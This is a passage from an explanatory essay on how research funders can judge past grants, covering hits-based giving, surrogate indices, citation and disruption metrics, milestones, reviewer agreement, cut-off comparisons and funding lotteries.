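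That is mostly right as a defence of one grant, because a failure that was likely anyway is weak evidence of a poor choice. But it doesn't show whether the fund's other grants succeeded, and one commenter asked, "are we hitting?" This commenter wanted the fund to label its hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could pick the examples afterwards, and to spend about 2 percent of its money on an outside evaluator. The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as a hit. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips had 450,000 players in eleven days, but participants in the same discussion could not agree on whether it had done any good. One knew of nobody it had drawn into safety research, while another knew several people who had found ideas about AI safety through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

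The objection that hits-based giving can excuse any run of failures therefore applies to a funder that says only that most of its grants will fail, but not to one that commits to a success rate and says what would count as a hit. If a funder claims a 10 percent success rate, 29 failures in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. If it claims 1 percent, a run would have to reach 299 failures to be that unlikely. Coefficient Giving says that its staff forecast the odds of success and that it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, so it has at least some of what is needed to test its record this way. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to prefer safer projects in some cases.

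A short list of triumphs can't replace the test, because a funder with no skill at choosing could produce one. If it made 6,000 grants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a spectacular success, it would expect six such successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford similarly suggested that poor selection could turn hits-based giving into random giving. He also wondered whether the strategy's reputation came from survivorship bias, since people tell stories about the risky bets that paid off and forget the others.

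Hurford offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would investigate. One idea was to add up the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and divide by their total spending. A more detailed plan would have compared 20 grants from funders that took big risks with 20 from funders that relied on evidence, without telling the judges who the funders were. With only 20 grants on each side, judges marking each grant as a hit or a miss could have reliably detected a difference in hit rates only if it was about as large as 10 percent against 47 percent. The project never reached the judging stage. In August 2017 Hurford reported that most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

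## Citations and intermediate milestones as stand-ins for long-run value

A funder that has to decide next year which programmes to renew can't wait three decades to see which ones succeeded, so it has to rely on proxies, usually citations to the papers it funded and the milestones its projects have reached. Both tend to correlate with success, but a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s shows why correlation isn't enough to make a proxy a safe guide.

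### The drugs that fixed the heartbeat

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, but *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), pointed out that nobody knew whether this saved lives. CAST recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs, and if one suppressed the extra beats, the patient was randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo. So before the main comparison began, the doctors already knew that the treatment improved the proxy, the number of extra beats, in these patients.

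The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that, in the early results, deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common in the treated groups.

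Extra heartbeats predicted death, but probably in large part because damaged heart muscle causes both. Suppressing the extra beats with drugs did not repair the muscle. The drugs also seem to have triggered fatal rhythms in some patients, and counting extra beats did not reveal this harm.

A proxy is valid only if the choice affects the long-run result entirely through the proxy and no unmeasured factor influences both the proxy and the result. The link between them must also be the same in new cases as in the past cases used to estimate it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause can lead analysts to overestimate long-run effects. It can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the proxy but worsens the result. For example, a change to a website might increase user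 activity this week but cause more users to leave over the year.

### Combining several proxies into one forecast

One early measure rarely captures every way a treatment affects a late result, but several together may come close. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to estimate an effect years before anyone can observe it. The method combines two datasets. The old one contains people's background characteristics *X*, their early results *S* and their late result *Y*. The new one comes from an experiment in which some people received a treatment (*W* = 1) and others did not (*W* = 0), and only the early results are available so far.

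The analyst first uses the old data to learn what late result to expect from each combination of early results and background:

*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

This prediction is the surrogate index. She then calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups. If chance assigned the treatment, the estimated long-run effect is

E[*h*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1] − E[*h*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0].

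In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum of test scores. Suppose that in past school records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.8 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.5 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.4 percentage points.

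The estimate is correct under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same background, nothing related to the results influenced who got the treatment. *Surrogacy* means that once the analyst knows a person's early results and background, also knowing whether they got the treatment doesn't help her predict their late result. *Comparability* means that the same early results and background predict the same late result in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how the estimate can go wrong. If the old adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in buying, so an index built on clicks alone would overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the site to the index would reduce the error.

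Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients at random and followed them for nine years. They treated the Riverside site as the new experiment and hid its late results. The old data came from 13,725 people at three other sites. The Riverside programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

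| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was nearly right, while the naive estimate was almost twice the true effect because the programme's early benefit faded. Athey and colleagues had the hidden results, so they could also check the assumptions. With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed because the early results left 5.2 points of the programme's effect unexplained. With six quarters, the unexplained effect shrank to 0.4 points. Comparability failed its test, but by only about one point.

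An analyst still waiting for long-run results can't run these checks, and she can't tell from her data whether the assumptions all hold. Those assumptions matter a great deal. When Athey and colleagues used six quarters of data but dropped the surrogacy assumption, the possible effect on employment ranged from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. They therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched the long-run results of several past experiments.

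Businesses can build such a record faster because their long run is shorter. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than a month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their raw revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Some companies use cruder methods, such as the "autosurrogate" described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice. An autosurrogate estimates the long-run effect on a metric as the short-run effect, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The naive estimate for GAIN is an autosurrogate with a factor of one. A factor of 0.55 would have been right after six quarters, but nobody in Riverside could have known that at the time.

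More recently, researchers have tried to relax the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for example, addresses cases where a hidden factor affects both early and late results. A research funder has the more basic problem of choosing what to use for *Y*. Anyone can look up employment after nine years, but there is no such figure for the value of a line of research. In practice, evaluators often use citations for the late result as well as the early one.

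### What early citations predict

Many studies of grant programmes count citations, and researchers have trained AI models on citation data to recognise promising work. Any weakness in citations as a measure of long-run value therefore affects both the studies and the models.

Early citations do carry information about later ones. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled the number of citations a paper has received *t* years after publication as

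*c*(*t*) = *m* [exp(*λ* Φ((ln *t* − *μ*) / *σ*)) − 1].

Here *λ* is how strongly the paper attracts citations compared with others, *μ* governs how soon they arrive, and *σ* governs how long they keep coming. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and *m* is a constant of about 30. Over time Φ approaches 1, so the final total is *m*(exp(*λ*) − 1) and depends only on *λ*. A paper ends up with about 52 citations if its *λ* is 1 and about 192 if its *λ* is 2, however slowly the citations begin.

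*λ* is hard to estimate from a few years of data. In a 2014 comment, Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks reported that the model produced implausible values and enormous errors for about 15 percent of papers, and that it predicted worse than early citation counts alone. The model's creators replied that this was overfitting, meaning the model had fitted noise in a short record, and that standard corrections remove it.

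Long-run value is harder to predict for the unusual work that hits-based funders hope to find. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles from 2001 in every field and called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the top 1 percent most cited, but less likely to be top-cited in the first few years. A funder that renewed grants based on three years of citations would therefore tend to drop this work before its value became clear.

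Some papers take much longer to be recognized. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched some 22 million papers for ones that attracted little notice for years and then a great deal. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and scored the paper by how far its actual counts fell below that line. One of the high scores went to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement, whose citations rose sharply only in the 1990s. The scores formed a continuous range, with no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Most neglected papers are never rediscovered, so low early citations are still some evidence against a paper.

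Even if citations predicted later citations perfectly, they could still be a poor guide to whether a finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and that the gap did not close after the failures became public. They used the results of three large replication projects. *Pandora's Box*, a summary of this research, gives the success rates as 39 percent in psychology, 61 percent of 18 studies in economics, and 62 percent of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

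The evidence since then is more mixed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate is associated with 14 percent fewer citations over 14 years, which is a modest correction. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* finds no relationship in psychology between citations and replicability. In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports an average advantage of 3.4 citations for papers from 2013 to 2020. But that study measured whether other people could reproduce a published model's results, which is an easier test than repeating an experiment on new subjects.

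The link may be weak because authors cite whatever helps their argument. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that striking, statistically significant results are especially useful for this, and scientists can produce such results by running many small studies and reporting the ones that work. Citations earned this way reflect a result's appeal more than its value. Funders also can't assume that someone has checked the most famous findings. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24.

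### The disruption index

A citation count doesn't distinguish a paper that changes its field's direction from a useful summary of what the field already knows. The disruption index, also called the CD index, is an attempt to do so by looking at what later papers cite alongside the paper in question. Over some period, often five years, let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Then

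CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

A score of 1 means that no one who cites the paper also cites the work it drew on, and a score of −1 means that everyone who cites the paper does.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score of papers and patents had fallen steeply over several decades. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to The Economist, the finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

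The dispute is about papers that appear to have no references. Such a paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *B* and *R* are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1. A software bug had left them out of the original study's histograms, though they still counted towards its averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had missed. Entries like these became rarer over time, which pulled the average down. Without the scores of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

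In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that about a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which do not normally have references. When Park and colleagues removed every paper without references from the critics' data, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. *Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026.

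Bad records clearly distorted the original averages, but removing them does not remove every sign of a decline. The published critique has a more cautious title than the 2024 version. As listed by VUB, the critics' university, the title refers to artefacts that "can partially drive" the decline. It is harder to say how much of the decline remains. With millions of papers, even a trivial decline is statistically significant, and because most scores lie close to zero, a small change can move a paper many places in the ranking. Park and colleagues also report a fall of 0.082 in the raw score, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Holst and colleagues had fitted the same kind of model and concluded that the decline in papers disappeared. The two teams still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the original data correctly.

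Even with perfect records, a disruption score from 1950 would not be comparable to one from 2010. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the growing number of citations distorts the index. As reference lists get longer, a later paper that cites a given work is more likely to cite one of that work's references too, which lowers the work's score.

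*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of those reporting a decline use the text of patents or the features of cars, and these provide better support than another citation count would. But Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so the list is far from 105 independent confirmations.

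A funder has a different use for the index. It needs to know whether a high score identifies valuable work, and on this the recent tests conflict:

- In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025), researchers named papers they considered disruptive or merely developmental. The disruptive ones averaged 0.21, in the top 1 percent, and would outscore a developmental one about 83 percent of the time. People asked for examples tend to name clear cases, so the index would probably do worse on ordinary papers.
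- *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 302 Nobel-winning papers and 278 that the American Physical Society had selected as milestones. Many scored high, but some came out as not disruptive at all.
- Review articles summarise earlier work, so they should score below the papers they cite. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that they do, until it excluded papers with no recorded references. That removed less than 3 percent of either group and reversed the result.
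- Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, ranked countries by their share of papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while China came 66th with 26.9 percent. They suggest that the index may partly reflect local citing habits. They also note that a paper with only three relevant later papers can score (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, well above the average for the papers that experts called disruptive.

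The index may help historians of science describe large groups of papers with good records, but it is too erratic for judging whether a single grant was worth making.

### Project milestones

A milestone is a target that a project should reach by a certain date, such as a working prototype after 18 months. The funder can check it sooner than citations and can choose it to suit the project. A milestone is more informative when good projects reach it much more often than poor ones do.

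Suppose 80 percent of good projects and 50 percent of poor ones reach a milestone, and the funder initially thinks a project is equally likely to be good or poor. By Bayes' rule, reaching the milestone raises the probability that the project is good to 62 percent, and missing it lowers the probability to 29 percent. If a harder milestone is reached by 40 percent of good projects and 5 percent of poor ones, reaching it raises the probability to 89 percent, but missing it lowers the probability only to 39 percent. An easy milestone is therefore mainly useful for identifying poor projects, and a funder that ends projects for missing a hard one will end many good ones. Some milestones, such as hiring three staff, show little more than that the project received its funding.

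These rates change once funding depends on the result. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the first milestone decides who gets renewed, teams will concentrate on it, and perhaps 95 percent of good projects and 90 percent of poor ones will reach it. Reaching it then raises the probability that a project is good only from 50 to 51 percent. A team might tune a prototype to pass one demonstration and neglect the problems that would stop it from working anywhere else. The milestone is then no longer a valid proxy, because the team can reach it without getting closer to the long-run goal.

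People may also change the measurement instead of the work. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that some services recorded a spike of arrivals just before eight minutes and very few just after, which suggests staff were adjusting the times. Research teams that write their own milestones have an easier option, which is to promise a result they already have or are nearly sure to get.

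A funder can limit the damage by judging progress on several measures at once, as Athey and colleagues suggest for tests that teachers might teach to. It can have an outsider test the prototype on a task the team has not seen. It can also pay for an honest attempt at a hard milestone whether or not the team succeeds, which gives the team less reason to choose an easy target or disguise a failure. The funder then needs someone who understands the work to judge whether the attempt was honest.

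## What reviewers' scores and funding cut-offs show about past grants

Most research funders already ask people who understand the work to judge it before it starts. The reviewers' scores stay on file, so years later an evaluator can check whether the projects the reviewers rated highest did best. She can also test whether funding made a difference by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. Both tests depend on how much a score reflects the proposal rather than whoever happened to review it.

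### Two reviewers, one proposal

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

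Reviewers normally meet before they settle on final scores. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports their agreement before and after discussion using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so reviewers had come to agree with their own panel but not with other panels.

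This was a hard test because NIH had funded all of these applications, some at once and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. It left open whether reviewers could tell a sound proposal from a hopeless one. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which had been rejected, and agreement was again low.

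Reviewers seem to agree more about weak work than strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. An experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, shows that some of that gap may be simple arithmetic.

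In 2014 and again in 2021, the conference's organisers sent about 10 percent of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how the 2021 organisers kept reviewers from knowing that a second copy of a paper existed. The organisers of the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give these results for 166 papers:

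| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, roughly a quarter. Committee 2 accepted only 51 percent of the papers that Committee 1 had accepted, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the programme. It rejected 82 percent of the papers that Committee 1 had rejected. Committee 2 rejected 73 percent of all the papers, and if it had chosen them at random, it would have matched about 73 percent of Committee 1's rejections and 27 percent of its acceptances. The committees did better than chance in both cases, and they agreed more about rejections largely because most papers were rejected.

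Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *e*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Organisers can correct for generosity, but half of the remaining variation is personal opinion.

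Agreement between reviewers varies among other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites average agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a European Union programme, perhaps because most of the proposals were strong. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, mostly had small effects on disagreement.

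Funders might not want to remove all disagreement among reviewers even if they could. *Registered report protocol* points out that reviewers with different expertise notice different things. Agreement also doesn't make reviewers right. Cortes and Lawrence observe that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other and still choose badly.

### Do better scores lead to better results?

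Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced because they had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores had more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores vary little.

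In the largest test of grant reviewers, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile that ranks it against others the same committee reviewed, and lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents.

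The adjustments matter because a committee that simply rewarded famous names would also appear to predict success. The difference in citations was 19 percent before any adjustment, so most of the reviewers' apparent foresight remained after the adjustments. Lars Lefgren, an economist who worked on the basketball study, told Science News that reviewers "on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

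Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If you pick one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant will have the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

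The two sets of numbers are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each additional point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points went with 96 fewer. That is a large difference when the typical grant has about 128. But citations also varied enormously among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 606. The standard deviation of the scores was about 5.6, so the share of variation that scores explain is

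(9.6 × 5.6 / 606)² ≈ 0.008, or just under 1 percent.

A funder with thousands of grants benefits from a 15 percent difference in the average, even though luck and other factors matter far more in any single grant. The worse scores were left out, but even if the scores were as spread out as in Li and Agha's full sample, they would explain under 3 percent of the variation, assuming the slope stayed the same.

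Fang and colleagues also emphasise that grants with neighbouring scores mostly did not differ significantly in citations. This is weak evidence against the reviewers, because with roughly 5,000 grants at each score, chance alone typically makes neighbours differ by about 12 citations, enough to hide a real difference of 9.6. Their point about timing is stronger. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

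Neither analysis covers the proposals that NIH rejected. A rejected scientist may drop the project or continue it with less money, so a disappointing result would not show that the reviewers were right. Li and Agha therefore studied only funded grants, so a committee could have rejected an excellent proposal without affecting their results. About 1 percent of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores suggested, probably because NIH staff had good reasons for funding them anyway. This selection effect makes poor scores look less informative than they are.

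### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

To find out what the money achieved, an evaluator needs to compare the winners with similar applicants who were rejected. A cut-off comparison, also called regression discontinuity, uses applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line. Reviewers' disagreement helps make these two groups similar. If a different reviewer could easily have moved a score by two points, an application near the line is funded or rejected largely by luck.

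Suppose higher scores are better and the evaluator wants to know how a grant affects the number of papers a scientist publishes. She plots papers against scores, fits one line to the applicants below the cut-off and another to those above it, and extends both to the cut-off. If the lines don't meet there, the gap is the effect of crossing it. Funders make exceptions, so she also measures how much crossing the cut-off raises the chance of funding. The effect of a grant is then

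(*Y*⁺ − *Y*⁻) / (*F*⁺ − *F*⁻),

where *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻ are the expected numbers of papers just above and just below the cut-off, and *F*⁺ and *F*⁻ are the chances of funding there. If applicants just above publish 12 papers and have a 90 percent chance of funding, while those just below publish 11 and have a 10 percent chance, the effect of a grant is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 papers. She doesn't simply compare funded with unfunded applicants, because staff who rescue a near miss may know something good about it.

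Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off works only if nothing else that affects the result jumps there. That assumption would fail if well-connected applicants could get their scores changed just enough to pass. One check is to count applicants on each side, since such changes would leave too few just below the cut-off and too many just above. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, ran this check on NIH applications and found no significant jump. They also compared 561 narrow winners with 623 narrow losers on ten characteristics, including earlier papers and citations, and found no significant differences. Such checks can make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

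Even a perfect cut-off comparison measures the effect of a grant only for applicants near the line. Far above it, a grant might make no difference to a famous laboratory that would have found the money elsewhere, or a huge difference to an outstanding project that only this funder understood. The gap at the line would be the same in both cases. That gap is the right number for a funder deciding whether to support slightly more applicants, but a funder deciding whether to close the whole programme needs the average effect on all its winners.

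### What happened to the near misses

Lefgren and Brian Jacob used a cut-off comparison on NIH grants in 2011. Wang and colleagues cite that study as consistent with their own finding that narrow losers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers over ten years as narrow winners. The losers did not go without funding for long. An average grant was worth $1.3 million over five years, but the losers' NIH funding over that period was less than $0.3 million below the winners', and about the same in the next five years. The comparison therefore measures the effect of winning one round, which is much smaller than the effect of having money instead of none.

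Thijs Bol and colleagues followed early-career applicants to the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research and found that those who narrowly won a grant later obtained more funding than those who narrowly missed one. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have. The gap arose partly because those who missed out applied less often afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*.

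Wang and colleagues studied scientists who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the narrow losers' papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the narrow winners'. A narrow loss also seemed to raise the chance of leaving the NIH system permanently by 12.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggested that early failure drives some people out but makes those who persevere better scientists.

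Another possible explanation for the gap is that the weaker losers left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners who had many papers but few hits until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that departures could not explain the whole gap.

*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports how a team led by Vincent Traag at the Research on Research Institute tested both effects on more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. Of the applicants who had won an early grant, 26 percent later received funding, compared with 15 percent of those who had not. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, so most of the overall gap comes from differences between the applicants. The small gap near the line could still be due to chance, but the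 team also found signs of a Matthew effect when it used a statistical model to analyse all the applications. The effect arose mainly because winners applied again more often, and reviewers did not seem to favour them.

RoRI also found the setback effect, but only among people near the line who applied again five years later. In that group, the losers' papers from the years in between had 6.35 times as many citations as the average paper in their field, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' papers. The losers' advantage disappeared when the team included everyone near the line.

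In an invented example of how this can happen, 100 scientists narrowly win a grant, 100 narrowly miss one, and all of them publish equally often. Half of each group are strong scientists, with hits making up 20 percent of their papers, and half are weaker, with 10 percent. The funding decision doesn't change anyone's work. Winners apply again however their research is going, while losers mostly apply again only if theirs is going well.

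| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientists who apply again | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Weaker scientists who apply again | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Hit rate, everyone | 15% | 15% |
| Hit rate, those who apply again | 15% | 19% |

Rejection has improved no one's work, but rejected applicants seem to have improved by four points because of collider bias. Both the funding decision and the quality of someone's work affect whether they apply again, so looking only at those who do creates a link between rejection and quality.

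Wang and colleagues' correction doesn't solve the problem in this example. Removing ten of the weaker winners leaves 50 people in each group but raises the winners' hit rate only to 16 percent. The losers who applied again are still a more select group than the remaining winners.

RoRI had no NIH data, so it can't show that this happened at the NIH. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they followed everyone who kept publishing, whether or not they applied again, though people who stop publishing may be a select group too. Still, there are good reasons to doubt that failure made anyone better. Wang and colleagues' cut-off estimates only just reached statistical significance, and RoRI found no setback effect at any of its funders when it looked ten years ahead. One referee of the RoRI paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, noted that even the five-year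 effect seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. However, RoRI could not follow applicants who went to a different funder.

Traag recommends that funders tell applicants who narrowly missed funding how close they came, and encourage the strongest to try again. A funder that believed rejection was good for people might do nothing for these applicants. One of the six funders, Luxembourg's FNR, has introduced an initiative that it says fits Traag's advice.

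## Funding lotteries as experiments

A cut-off comparison relies on the luck in reviewers' scores near the funding line. Some funders now add luck deliberately through partial randomisation, in which reviewers screen proposals for quality and the winners are then drawn by lottery from some or all of those that pass. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) say in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that funders' strongest motive for it is fairness. It also gives evaluators a rare comparison group of rejected proposals that differ from the winning ones only by chance.

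### Where the draw comes in

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) awards some grants by lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, which offers up to about €175,000 over two years for ideas too risky for conventional funding. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Staff first check the paperwork. Two members of the fund's board, who aren't told who wrote the proposals, then score each one from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach. An international jury decides which of the best proposals are worthy of funding and recommends some of these for immediate funding. The board draws about as many again from the other worthy proposals, using sealed letters. Winners never learn whether they were picked by the jury or by lot.

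The University of Leeds used chance only to break ties when it distributed money for improving its research culture. Davies and Ingram report in *Sceptics and champions* that reviewers judged 26 proposals on six yes-or-no criteria. Six proposals met all the criteria and received funding, 14 failed, and six fell just short. Leeds had enough money to fund one of those last six, so it drew lots among them.

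The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, instead puts every proposal that passes its quality threshold into the draw. A few funders hold the lottery before the review. The Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods* describes two such programmes, Villum Experiment in Denmark and Freiraum in Germany. Researchers submit a short expression of interest, and only those drawn may write a full proposal. About 280,000 people are eligible for Freiraum, so reviewing a full proposal from everyone interested could be impractical.

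An evaluator could compare one winner with five losers at Leeds, and hundreds of each at the British Academy. A lottery held before review tests the effect of being allowed to apply. If reviewers then fund one in five of the people drawn, the average difference between drawn and undrawn researchers is only a fifth of the effect of a grant, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many people as detecting the full effect would.

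### Why winners and losers are comparable

For each researcher in a draw, let *Y*(1) be the number of papers she would publish with the grant and *Y*(0) the number she would publish without it. Nobody can observe both. But the draw doesn't depend on talent, reputation or anything else about her, so on average the losers show what the winners would have done without the money. Therefore

E[*Y* | won] − E[*Y* | lost] = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)].

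An evaluator can estimate the average effect of winning a funding lottery by comparing the average publication records of winners and losers. She doesn't have to assume that nothing else changes at a funding cut-off, and the estimate applies to every proposal in the draw, including those far from any cut-off. One group may still happen to contain more talented people, especially if both groups are small, but the margin of error allows for this.

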